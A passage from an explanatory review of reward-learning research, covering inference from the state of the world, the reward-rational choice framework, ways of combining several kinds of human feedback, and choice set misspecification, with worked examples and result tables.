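The inferred reward function usually ranks the observed state highest, because Alice is assumed to have worked towards it. A robot that pursued only this reward would therefore often do nothing. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias" and suggests using the inference as a prior belief that the robot updates as it interacts with the person. In the 2019 tests, the robot pursued a weighted sum of the inferred reward and a reward that the researchers had deliberately left incomplete.

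They compared this with following the specified reward alone and with two ways of discouraging side effects. One penalised any change in the room's features. The other, relative reachability, penalised actions that made other states harder to reach. The table shows which robots behaved as intended.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
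|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples in a basket | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, full reward given | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
| Batteries, reward for the door only | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The train moved by itself, so a robot had to distinguish the effects of Alice's actions from other changes. The robot penalized for change broke the train to keep it in place. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences gave no weight to the train's location, because her preferences didn't help explain it. In the apple test, the specified reward was zero, and the robot had to infer from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked. In the battery tests, Alice had used one of two batteries to keep the train running.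 The robot correctly inferred that she wanted the train to run. However, it also inferred that she disliked having batteries, because that would have explained the missing battery almost as well.

No sensible route from Alice's known starting point went near the distant vase, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the researchers instead let her start anywhere with equal probability, some of her possible routes would have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it.

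Shah and colleagues also gave the learner wrong values of T. If it assumed too few steps, it stayed uncertain about what Alice wanted. If it assumed too many, it still learned what to avoid but got worse at learning tasks, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps, for example, doesn't seem to care much about apples. These experiments used small worlds with hand-coded features and known rules, and they cautioned that the method might not tolerate such errors as well in real environments.

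### Simulating backwards in larger tasks

In robot control, there are too many possible pasts to sum over, so *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) samples pasts backwards from the observed state. One neural network predicts the person's previous action, and another predicts the state before it. The learner then simulates forwards from the start of each sampled past, using the behavior of a person with the current candidate reward.

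The update increases the weight on features that are more common in the backward simulations than in the forward ones. Suppose the vase is intact but the candidate reward favours breaking it. The vase is then intact in the backward simulations and broken in the forward ones, so the update makes breaking it less rewarding.

The features came from a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct states. Learning them from the observed state alone would probably have produced a useless reward function, such as one that assigns a reward of 1 to that exact state and 0 to all others.

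Lindner and colleagues tested the method, Deep RLSP, on simulated bodies with continuous movement. They took states from an agent trained on the true reward and compared Deep RLSP with a simple baseline that rewarded similarity to those states without accounting for how the agent reached them. The table gives the average true reward over three runs when each method was given a single state.

| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Similarity to the state |
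|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1000 | 303 | 6 |
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 4591 | 6466 |
| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 5730 | 12,443 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3363 | 1850 | 2537 |

The baseline did better on three of the four tasks, although some of the differences are within the noise. The pendulum average for Deep RLSP has a standard error of 299, so its runs differed widely. Running may be easy to recognise from one state, since the state includes the speed of each joint. Simulating the past helped more with unusual skills. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though it sometimes fell over, while the baseline produced nothing similar. Learning to jump took 50 states.

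The backward simulations covered at most ten steps, because errors in the networks accumulated and results with up to 30 steps were worse. Lindner and colleagues also gave up information about where the person started, to train the networks on more varied data.

More recent work uses the state of a person's surroundings for other tasks. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which a robot puts new objects away in a partly arranged room. Models did best when they combined several sources of context, such as earlier observations of the user's arrangements and the objects already in place. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested language-model agents in 205 simulated scenarios where the user's request had unstated requirements, such as not deleting files the user had marked as favourites. The best of the 16 models,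 GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the scenarios, but developers have since released stronger models.

### How the framework changes the method

Jeon and colleagues treat the state itself as the choice. The choice set contains every state in which Alice could have left the room, and each state grounds to the uniform distribution over the pasts that end in it. The original method exponentiates the reward of each past and sums the results. The framework's version instead averages the rewards before exponentiating.

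Suppose ten pasts lead to state X, one with reward 2 and nine with reward 0, while the only past that leads to state Y has reward 1. Let β = 1.

| | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | e² + 9 = 16.39 | e = 2.72 | 0.86 |
| Framework's version | e^0.2 = 1.22 | e = 2.72 | 0.31 |

Most of the gap comes from the number of pasts. If the original method averaged the ten exponentials instead of adding them, the probability of X would drop to 0.38. The rest comes from averaging before taking the exponential, which gives less weight to the one good past.

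Jeon and colleagues' likelihood can make the opposite prediction from the original method's, though they call it "almost the same as the original". As β grows, the original method's probability for X approaches 1, because a perfectly rational Alice takes the past with reward 2. Under the framework's version, the probability of Y approaches 1 instead, because Y's average reward is higher. This version models someone who picks a final state and reaches it by a random route, which is an odd way to model a person walking around their own home.

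According to Jeon and colleagues, the two versions would agree if probabilities were proportional to rewards instead of their exponentials. Agreement also requires every state to have the same number of pasts. In this example, the linear rule gives X a probability of 0.67 under the original method and 0.17 under the framework's version.

A different grounding wouldn't remove the discrepancy. No distribution over the ten pasts has an expected reward above 2, and even if X were grounded only to its best past, the choice formula would give it a probability of e² / (e² + e) = 0.73, which is below 0.86. The original method therefore cannot be a reward-rational choice between X and Y.

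The state of the world reflects a reward-rational choice, but the choice was of a whole sequence of past actions, and the learner sees only part of it. Jeon and colleagues could have kept the original likelihood by treating the state as a partly hidden demonstration and adding up the probabilities of all the demonstrations consistent with it. The framework would then need an extra step, because its definition assumes that the learner knows which option the person chose. They avoided this step by changing the model of the person. They illustrated their version in a grid world but did not test it against the original.

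The number of pasts can matter a great deal. Suppose that only one possible past in 1,000 leaves a house of cards standing. The learner thinks Alice is equally likely to be indifferent, with a reward of 0 for every past, or to value the house at 3. Under the original method, an indifferent Alice almost never leaves a house behind, so finding one raises the probability that she values it from 0.5 to 0.95. In the framework's version, an indifferent Alice is as likely to choose a room with a house as a room without one. The probability then rises only to 0.66, and it could not exceed two thirds however much she valued the house.

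Counting pasts also has a drawback, because the count depends on how finely the model describes them. If a more detailed model split the single past leading to Y into ten nearly identical ones, the original method would lower the probability of X from 0.86 to 0.38, while the framework's version would still give 0.31.

### Assumptions about the past

Both versions need a time horizon, and a longer one makes the learner more confident. The table shows how strongly the learner believes the rug matters when the robot finds it clean, depending on how many times the learner assumes the owner has crossed the room.

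| Assumed crossings | Original method | Framework's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.894 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.947 |

If the owner bought the rug yesterday and has crossed the room only once since, a learner that assumes five crossings will be far too confident.

The 2019 method also assumes that Alice's plan ended just as the robot arrived. If she has covered the floor with dust sheets before painting, the learner may conclude that she likes dust sheets. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen et al., 2023) avoids both assumptions when inferring which goal someone is heading for. Its method considers paths of every length through the observed state and treats the observation as equally likely to come at any moment along a path. In a 7-by-7 grid, an earlier method needed over 300,000 sampled paths per goal, while the new method gave comparable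 results with 10. Its inferences also matched people's judgements in three experiments.

The original method can use whatever the learner knows about the starting state, including that some starting states are more likely than others. The framework's version weights all pasts equally, so it can rule out a starting state but can't treat one as possible but unlikely.

The framework's version has the same problem with other causes. Suppose a trodden rug recovers by itself 99 percent of the time. A clean rug is then almost no evidence about the owner, and the original method leaves the belief that the rug matters at 0.501. The framework's version raises that belief to 0.731 whatever the chance of recovery, because it counts the past in which the rug recovered as one of three equally likely ways to get a clean rug.

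Neither version can distinguish a result Alice wanted from one she merely put up with, unless the reward function includes her other goals. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess doesn't show how clean he would like the room to be. Other people may also have affected the room's state, but both versions assume it reflects one person's preferences.

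People also have preferences that are met without their help. Shah and colleagues point out that humans want oxygen in the atmosphere but did nothing to put it there, so their method would not infer that anyone cares about it.

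## Several kinds of feedback at once, and the choice among them

Someone who lives with a robot will give it several kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues imagine a robot that learns from demonstrations in training and from physical corrections at work, until someone switches it off early. The framework gives each of these events a probability under every candidate reward function, so the learner can combine the feedback by multiplying the probabilities.

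### Multiplying the evidence

Suppose a person has made the choices c₁ to cₙ, each from its own choice set. If the choices are independent given the reward function, then

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, Cₙ).

Each factor is the choice formula with its own grounding and β. Independence given the reward means that if we knew what the person wanted, one choice would not help us predict another.

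Suppose the owner in the rug example picks AROUND over OVER in a comparison and, on another day, stops a robot that is heading OVER. The comparison choice is 3.3 times as likely if the rug matters as if it doesn't, and the stop is 6.1 times as likely. Together they are 20.1 times as likely, which raises the belief that the rug matters from 0.5 to 0.953. The comparison alone would have raised it to 0.766, and the stop alone to 0.860.

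The product overstates the evidence if the choices have a common cause other than the reward. Suppose the learner shows the owner the same comparison twice, and the owner repeats the first answer from memory. The learner's belief rises to 0.915, although the second answer gave no new information about the reward.

Jeon and colleagues worked through an example that combined a hand-written reward function, an improved trajectory and a comparison, a combination they describe as novel. For their robot arm, the learner considered 1,371 possible weightings of efficiency, distance from the person and distance from the table, and treated each piece of feedback as a set of inequalities.

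1. The hand-written reward function gave the three features equal weight and produced the right motion in two training scenes. Many other weightings produced the same motion there, but some of them led to bad paths in two test scenes.
2. The robot then proposed an inefficient path that stayed too close to the table, and the person supplied a more efficient one. This ruled out weightings that gave up a lot of efficiency to stay near the table.
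3. The comparison was between two further paths, and the person again preferred the more efficient one. Every weighting that remained gave the right path in all four scenes.

Jeon and colleagues chose the true weights and worked out what someone with those weights could have answered, so no real person took part. The case shows how different kinds of feedback can each provide information the others lack, but not how many questions a robot would usually need.

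### Choosing what to ask for

A learner that can use several kinds of feedback can also choose which to request. Jeon and colleagues suggest picking the kind i with the highest expected information gain, which is the average of

log [P(c | r, Cᵢ) / P(c | Cᵢ)].

The average runs over the reward functions the learner considers possible and over the choices a person might make under each. P(c | Cᵢ) is the probability of the choice given only the learner's current belief. The gain is high if the learner can't predict the person's choice but someone who knew the reward function could.

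The best request depends on what the learner already believes. At even odds, a comparison of AROUND with OVER and a chance to stop the robot on its way OVER each provide 0.30 bits of information. After the owner has stopped the robot once, the comparison provides 0.16 bits and another chance to stop it provides 0.14, so the learner should ask for the comparison.

Jeon and colleagues tested active selection with demonstrations and comparisons on eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 cells. The reward depended on the colour of each cell, with one weight each for red, green and blue. The learner asked ten questions about four of the grids, and the researchers measured regret on the other four. They simulated the answers, which were always correct, and averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

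Demonstrations ruled out many reward functions at first, but further demonstrations soon added little. Comparisons ruled them out more slowly but eventually left fewer. A learner that could request either kind of feedback reached lower regret than one limited to demonstrations, and needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons.

The experiment used a simpler rule than information gain, in which the learner asks for whichever feedback leaves the smallest set of possible reward functions. The researchers scored demonstrations by the average size of the remaining set, but comparisons by its size after the less helpful answer. This favours demonstrations whenever the learner chooses between the two. It doesn't explain the whole pattern, because demonstrations also had an early lead when each kind of feedback was tested alone.

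A proof by Larian and colleagues helps explain why demonstrations level off. A demonstration shows that one path is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point, but it doesn't rank those other paths against each other. If the owner demonstrates AROUND, a learner that uses inequalities cannot determine whether OVER is better or worse than HALT. The robot would need this ranking in a room where furniture blocks the way around, and comparisons can supply it.

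Larian and colleagues also measured the size of the set of rewards that remained possible in one small grid world after 1 to 20 pieces of randomly chosen feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest set throughout this range, although the set left by comparisons was nearly as small by 15 to 20 pieces. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set.

This supports a sequence that other researchers had already set by hand in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which starts with demonstrations and then refines the result with comparisons chosen by the robot. It also specifies when the robot should stop asking. The best sequence still depends on the person, since Ghosal and colleagues found that the most valuable kind of feedback changes with β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests changing the kind of feedback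 during a session, because people may become less reliable as they tire.

### The choice of feedback as evidence

Sometimes the person decides which kind of feedback to give, and Jeon and colleagues treat this meta-choice as evidence too. For example, someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path has also rejected every available correction.

They model this in two stages. The person first chooses a kind of feedback and then makes a choice within it. Let V(Cᵢ) be the average reward the person can expect from using kind i, given how they would choose within it:

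V(Cᵢ) = Σ P(c | r, Cᵢ) · R(c).

The probability that the person uses kind i is

P(Cᵢ | r) = exp(β₀ · V(Cᵢ)) / Σ exp(β₀ · V(Cⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all the available kinds. The probability of a particular choice c is then

P(c | r) = Σ P(Cᵢ | r) · P(c | r, Cᵢ).

This last sum has only one term unless several kinds of feedback include the same option. The new coefficient β₀ measures how reliably the person picks the better kind of feedback. The ordinary β covers mistakes in giving that feedback, such as failing to push a heavy robot arm far enough.

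Suppose the robot is heading over the rug. Its owner can use the off button, which offers a choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue, or a push, which offers a choice between changing its path and letting it continue. The table shows the robot's belief, after the owner stops it, that the rug matters.

| β₀ | Pushes can only move the robot to another part of the rug | A push can send the robot AROUND |
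|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| 1 | 0.904 | 0.761 |
| 10 | 0.986 | 0.0004 |

At β₀ = 0, the owner picks the kind of feedback at random, so the stop provides the same evidence as it would if the button were the only option. In the middle column, pushing doesn't help an owner who wants to protect the rug. At β₀ = 1, such an owner uses the button 68 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for an owner who doesn't care about the rug, so the stop is stronger evidence that the owner wants to protect it.

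In the last column, the meta-choice is instead evidence that the owner doesn't care about the rug. An owner who cares does best by pushing the robot AROUND, so they are less likely to stop it. With β₀ = 10, the learner becomes almost certain that the rug doesn't matter. This conclusion could be badly wrong if the owner pressed the button only because it was closer.

The two-stage model also stretches the framework's definition of a grounding, which normally maps an option to the same behaviour under every reward function. Here, the grounding depends on the reward function r, because the behaviour that follows from choosing to push depends on what the person wants.

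Jeon and colleagues limit the meta-choice to feedback that people give on purpose, which excludes the state in which they leave a room. Modeling the meta-choice is also unnecessary if the robot decides which kind of feedback to request, because the person then never chooses between kinds. The plain product is a reasonable model in that case.

### The lava experiment

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where a robot had to reach a goal without crossing lava. A simulated person could switch the robot off or correct its path. Switching it off was best in one layout, where every correction led through lava, while a correction was best in the other.

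The researchers compared a learner that used the meta-choice with one that considered only the options within the kind of feedback it received. In the first layout, the meta-choice learner became more confident that lava was bad. In the second, it learned more about the value of reaching the goal, because the person could have stopped the robot and didn't. It also had lower regret in new environments, and its advantage grew with β₀, starting from none at β₀ = 0.

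In those tests the learner knew the person's β₀. A further experiment tested the effect of assuming the wrong value. The simulated person had a β₀ of 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5, the learner assumed values from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 random reward functions. When the person picked the kind of feedback at random but the learner assumed a deliberate choice, the learner's beliefs were far from the correct posterior and its expected regret was high. Assuming the wrong β₀ changed the beliefs very little if the person was at least moderately deliberate.

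Assuming the correct β₀ didn't always give the lowest regret. This may be because the researchers calculated regret as if the robot acted on a reward function drawn at random from its posterior. Overconfidence can help such a robot because it then draws unlikely reward functions less often. Jeon and colleagues advise ignoring the meta-choice if a person seems bad at choosing between kinds of feedback, but the learner would need a way to notice this, and the experiment doesn't provide one.

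### What the reviewers objected to

Four anonymous reviewers assessed Jeon and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS 2020. All saw value in a common framework, but three raised objections relevant to the framework's purpose.

One reviewer wrote that the best formalisms work like a periodic table, where arranging what is known reveals something new, and that this formalism had revealed no new method. Another asked what new things researchers could now do, and noted that the paper had no empirical evaluation. This reviewer also suspected that researchers had kept the kinds of feedback separate for a good reason. Converting every kind to trajectories can be inefficient, for instance if a robot has to consider every trajectory consistent with a sentence.

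Jeon and colleagues replied with new experiments, and the first of these reviewers then recommended acceptance. The published paper includes the tests of active selection and the meta-choice. It also describes a hypothetical kind of feedback called credit assignment, in which a person picks the best stretch of a given length from a trajectory. The choice set contains all stretches of that length, and the grounding maps each stretch to itself, so the choice formula applies directly. The paper doesn't test this example, but it shows how the recipe could handle a new kind of feedback.

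A third reviewer objected that the framework ignored how hard each kind of feedback is to give. Demonstrating may be easier than judging for driving, for example, but is harder for flying a helicopter. Jeon and colleagues responded in the published paper that this difficulty is easy to add to the formula for information gain, and that the meta-choice could include the person's effort, but they tested neither addition.

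At even odds in the rug example, a comparison gives 0.30 bits and a demonstration gives 0.28. If watching two crossings takes twice as long as demonstrating one, the demonstration gives almost twice as much information per minute. This arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to find out how much time and effort each kind of feedback takes for a particular person.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) assigns each feedback format a number for the time or mental effort it requires from the person, and a probability that reflects how much the person likes using it. The robot uses both to decide which format to request. The method assumes that an expert has supplied these numbers or that the robot has learned them beforehand. It treats a person's preferences between formats as constant, so it can't represent someone who gets tired of giving demonstrations.

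One reviewer also proposed an experiment to test whether real people choose between kinds of feedback as the framework predicts. The published experiments used only simulated feedback.

### Six kinds of feedback, averaged

Later researchers have done much more of the empirical work the reviewers wanted, still mostly with simulated people. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each gave a robot arm one demonstration and ten comparisons. When the robot's model lacked one of the features people cared about, an earlier method for combining demonstrations and comparisons got worse with more comparisons, because it treated every answer as information about the two features in its model. The new method did better in this case.

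Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained separate reward models on six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. Their ten environments included simulated walking, object manipulation and motorway driving. The researchers generated the 10,000 pieces of feedback in each dataset from the true reward or from agents trained on it.

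Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally gave the best results, although demonstrations were best for a simulated swimmer. The advantage of descriptions may come partly from how they were simulated. Metz and colleagues grouped similar situations and gave the learner each group's average true reward. A person would have to put accurate numbers on thousands of situations to provide the same information, and the researchers acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect.

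One method combined the six kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of their separate reward models. A second version gave more weight to models that were more certain. For a running cheetah, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. In earlier trials on the cheetah, every pair of feedback types without corrections did better than either type alone, while including corrections tended to make the combination perform worse.

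When two choices support each other, multiplying their likelihoods makes the learner more certain than either choice would alone, while averaging the separate predictions does not. In the rug example, the average reward of OVER is −0.30 after the comparison and −0.58 after the stop. Averaging these two results gives −0.44, which is less certain than the stop alone, whereas multiplying the likelihoods gives −0.86. The results from Metz and colleagues are therefore a test of using many kinds of feedback, but not of the framework's rule for combining them.

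### Four kinds of feedback in one posterior

Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL, learns a single reward function by multiplying the likelihoods of comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. A neural network estimates the mean reward for each action in each state, along with a measure of uncertainty. Training adjusts the network to make all the feedback probable, using an approximation to the posterior that is fast enough for larger problems.

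Earlier methods often compute a separate error for each kind of feedback and add them up with weights set by the researcher. MAVRL needs no such weights because it adds the logarithms of the likelihoods, which is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. The assumed noise in each kind of feedback determines its weight instead. If the learner assumes that demonstrations are very reliable, they strongly influence the result.

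MAVRL also departs from the choice formula. It treats a rating as a noisy measurement of a trajectory's reward, sorted into one of several ordered categories. For stops, it assumes that the person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes accumulate. The probability of a stop at step τ, if there has been none before, is

1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δₜ).

Δₜ is how far the action at step t falls short of the best available one, λ is how strict the person is, and ρ is how much earlier mistakes still count. The formula contains no comparison with a halted robot. This supports part of the reviewer's suspicion, namely that a shared reward function is enough to combine different kinds of feedback, even if each kind has its own model.

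The main experiments used three grid worlds and three control tasks. On each grid, the learner with all four kinds of feedback received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 1 demonstration and 256 stops. This was more feedback than any single-kind learner received, so Baur and colleagues also ran a test in which each learner received the same total, 256 pieces of feedback for Lunar Lander and 64 for every other task. Scores again run from 0 (random behaviour) to 100 (training on the true reward).

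| Task | Best single kind | All four kinds | Best single kind, equal totals | All four kinds, equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

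Combining all four kinds of feedback helped on every grid when it meant more feedback in total. That advantage disappeared when the totals were equal, and on the trap grid the combination did clearly worse than comparisons alone. Some pairs still did well, such as demonstrations with ratings, which scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse one, well above any single kind. Adding a new kind of feedback can therefore be worthwhile, but limited feedback shouldn't be spread over every kind available.

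The equal-totals test also relied on information that a real learner would lack. For each combination, the researchers used the true reward to find the best way to divide the budget.

Learning jointly from all four kinds of feedback did much better than averaging separately trained reward functions. MAVRL, the joint method, scored 100.0 on the cliff grid and 95.3 on the trap grid, while averaging scored 54.9 and 47.3.

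In a further test, one kind of feedback was much less reliable than the learner assumed. On the cliff and sparse grids, MAVRL kept at least 90 percent of its score when the faulty feedback was comparisons, ratings or stops. When demonstrations were faulty, the score fell from 100 to 38.1 on the cliff grid and to 50.0 on the sparse one. Corrupting all four kinds at once lowered the score about as much as corrupting demonstrations alone. When likelihoods are multiplied, a source whose reliability is overestimated can outweigh several good ones. Baur and colleagues simulated all the feedback and name real human feedback as a next step.

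### Choosing environments as well as feedback

In July 2026 work by Larian and colleagues, a teacher who already knows the true reward function selects the feedback and wants to convey the function with as few examples as possible. This is easier than active selection, where the learner has to choose questions without knowing the answers.

Their algorithm first lists every inequality that any piece of feedback could establish in any training environment. It then works in two steps.

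1. It repeatedly picks the environment that offers the most inequalities not yet covered, until the chosen environments together offer all of them.
2. Within those environments, it repeatedly picks the demonstration, comparison, correction or stop that establishes the most inequalities still missing.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 50 small grid worlds and 50 grids with lava, holding back ten of each to measure regret. They repeated the procedure ten times with different random layouts and compared the algorithm with a teacher that picked the same amount of feedback at random. The algorithm led to zero regret on the held-back grid worlds and close to zero on those with lava, while the random teacher left more regret in both. The algorithm also covered every inequality on the list, while the random teacher covered only a small fraction.

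The kind of feedback affected how many environments the teacher needed. On the lava grids, the algorithm used an average of 5.5 environments with demonstrations and 12.0 with stops, because each stop gives information only about the path the robot was on. Stops were also the least reliable, leaving an average regret of 0.188 in a map of all 50 lava grids, while the other three kinds left none.

The algorithm first minimizes the number of environments, then the number of pieces of feedback. It counts a demonstration the same as a comparison, so the reviewer's objection about the effort of giving feedback still applies. The simulated teacher also never makes mistakes, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

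## When the learner is wrong about the options

A shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but the shopper never noticed it because its packaging is dull. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to introduce choice set misspecification, in which the learner assumes a different set of options from the one the person really had.

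The framework needs a choice set but gives no method for finding an implicit one. A person may lack an option because they didn't notice it, the controls don't allow it or they aren't skilled enough. Researchers usually assume that a person could have demonstrated anything the robot can do. The same problem affects language models. Zeng and colleagues list complete information about the available choices as a limiting assumption when a learner infers a reward from demonstrated responses.

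Suppose the rug matters to the robot's owner, but their remote control can only send the robot straight ahead, so every demonstration they give is OVER. A learner that assumes all three options were available gives this demonstration probability 0.090 if the rug matters and 0.665 if it does not. Its belief that the rug matters falls from 0.5 to 0.119, and the robot starts crossing the rug. If the learner instead assumes that OVER was the only option, the demonstration has probability 1 either way and the belief stays at 0.5.

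### Five classes of error

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by where the best option lies and how the learner's assumed set of options differs from the person's actual set. The best option is either available to the person or found only in the learner's set. The learner's set can be too small, too large, or partly overlapping with the person's, so that each contains options the other lacks. This gives five classes rather than six, because a set that is too small can't contain a best option that the person lacks. Freedman and colleagues leave out cases in which the person picks something outside the learner's set. In those cases, the learner can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour.

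The researchers compared the classes in four grid worlds of 20 by 20 cells, where a robot had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The reward had weights for touching lava, reaching the goal and each time step. The learner knew the weight on the goal and had to infer the other two. For each class and grid, they drew six random pairs of choice sets from a list of demonstrations that were each optimal under some reward function. A simulated person then gave the best demonstration in their own set.

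One learner interpreted the demonstration using the person's true choice set, and another used the wrong one. Regret here is the true reward lost by using the wrong set, so it is negative if the wrong set leads to better behaviour.

| Best option open to the person? | Learner's set | Mean regret | Usual effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 | Too confident |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 | Not confident enough |
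| Yes | Overlapping | −0.001 | Too confident |
| No | Too large | 0.228 | Not confident enough |
| No | Overlapping | 2.059 | No clear pattern |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the high mean in the last row comes from a few severe failures. The worst of its 24 trials had a regret of 24.7, half of the total for that class. The highest regret was 1.2 for overlapping sets that both contained the best option, and 1.6 for sets that were too large and contained a best option the person lacked.

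The first two rows of the table mirror each other, and a theorem by Freedman and colleagues explains why. If a person would pick the same option from two choice sets, X and Y, the learner gets the same feedback from either one. When the person has X and the learner assumes Y, the regret is the reward from learning with X minus the reward from learning with Y. Swapping the sets reverses the subtraction, so the expected regret is zero if both cases are equally likely.

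That symmetry is unlikely to hold for real robots. If designers routinely assume that people can demonstrate everything, nearly all their errors go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

### Believing the opposite of the truth

Learning goes most wrong when the person's choice is the worst option in the learner's set. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a simulated person had only two routes, both long and through a lot of lava, and demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. The learner's set contained this route and several better ones, but not the person's other route. The learner concluded that the person liked lava and long journeys, when the person actually disliked both. When the set also included the person's other route, the learner correctly inferred that they disliked lava, but still inferred that they wanted a long journey.

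This complete reversal can happen only in the class with the highest regret. If the best option is available to the person, they choose it, so nothing in the learner's set is better. If the learner's set includes every option the person had, it includes at least one worse than the one they chose.

Including the worse options may not help much, though. Suppose the owner in the rug example can either send the robot OVER or leave it parked on the rug, and chooses OVER. Leaving it parked is worth −4 if the rug matters and 0 if it does not. A learner that knows these two options assigns a probability of 0.520 to the rug mattering. If it instead assumes the options are OVER, AROUND and HALT, that probability is 0.119. Adding the parked robot to those three options raises it only to 0.128, because AROUND and HALT still make OVER look like a poor choice for someone who cares about the rug.

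Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic bias. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as an end point. The person therefore demonstrated a long route through lava. The learner considered one more route, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and it took the demonstration as a rejection of that route, even though the person had never considered it. The regret was 0.666.

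Freedman and colleagues tentatively conclude from the randomised tests that designers should assume a large choice set. A larger set is more likely to contain everything the person could have done, which rules out the worst class. They also cite the negative average regret when the set is too large but the best option was open to the person. But that average, −0.04, has a standard error of about 0.10, so it doesn't show that large sets help. In both of their realistic examples, the peanuts and the person who considers only routes to the goal, the learner went wrong by assuming too many options.

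### The case for assuming few options

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. In their main example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints, and even at their best this person spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes they could have kept the cup level will infer that they wanted to spill the coffee.

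Suppose a demonstration can spill from zero to four quarters of a cup. The learner starts with equal belief in two reward functions, one that subtracts 1 for each quarter spilled, which means the person wants the cup upright, and one that adds 1. It then sees a demonstration that spills three quarters. With β = 1, if the learner assumes all five amounts were possible, its belief that the person wants the cup upright falls from 0.5 to 0.119. If it assumes the person could only have spilled three quarters or the whole cup, that belief rises to 0.731.

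Jonnavittula and Losey prove several results about a perfectly rational person, for whom β is infinite.

- A learner that assumes too many options rules out at least as many reward functions as it should, which makes it overconfident. In the worst case it becomes certain of a wrong reward function, because its set contains something better under the true one.
- A learner that assumes too few options rules out no more reward functions than it should. In the worst case its set contains only the demonstration, which fits every reward function, and it learns nothing.

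The robot can't simply wait for the person to reveal their options, because people who are teaching a robot try to show it good behaviour and may never show it the bad options. Suppose someone with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and turning it over has a reward 1 lower. After 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29 percent chance that they have ever turned it over.

Their algorithm therefore generates the choice set from the demonstrations. It assumes that the person could also have produced paths that are similar to each demonstration or simpler, and it creates these in three ways:

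- making small random changes to the path, as if the person's hand had slipped on the joystick
- finding a similar path that needs fewer commands
- finding a similar path on which the person changes commands less often.

The learner then applies the choice formula with only the demonstrations and these alternatives in the denominator. If the owner in the rug example steers the robot AROUND, driving straight OVER is a simpler alternative. With only these two options, the learner's belief that the rug matters rises to 0.766.

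The proofs don't fully cover this algorithm. They assume that the person had every option in the learner's set, but a generated path may be one the person couldn't have produced.

Jonnavittula and Losey tested the algorithm with simulated people in four environments. Some people had a limited view while steering around lava, some had slow reactions while balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and some had to drive three cars while controlling only one at a time. A learner that assumed people could demonstrate anything was overconfident compared with one that knew the true choice set. The algorithm was more cautious and better at inferring what people wanted from their poor demonstrations.

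They then ran a study with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to control a robot arm with seven joints. Each task included an obstacle to good teaching:

- To drop rubbish in a bin, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle, but participants could control only the position of its hand.
- While participants stacked a marker, the researchers added noise to the robot's motion.
- When participants carried a cup of coffee across a table, the movement also tilted the cup.

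The robot learned from three to five demonstrations per task. The new algorithm estimated the reward more accurately and led to lower regret than both a learner that assumed participants could demonstrate anything and one that considered only noisy versions of the demonstrations. Participants also rated the new algorithm significantly higher (p < 0.01).

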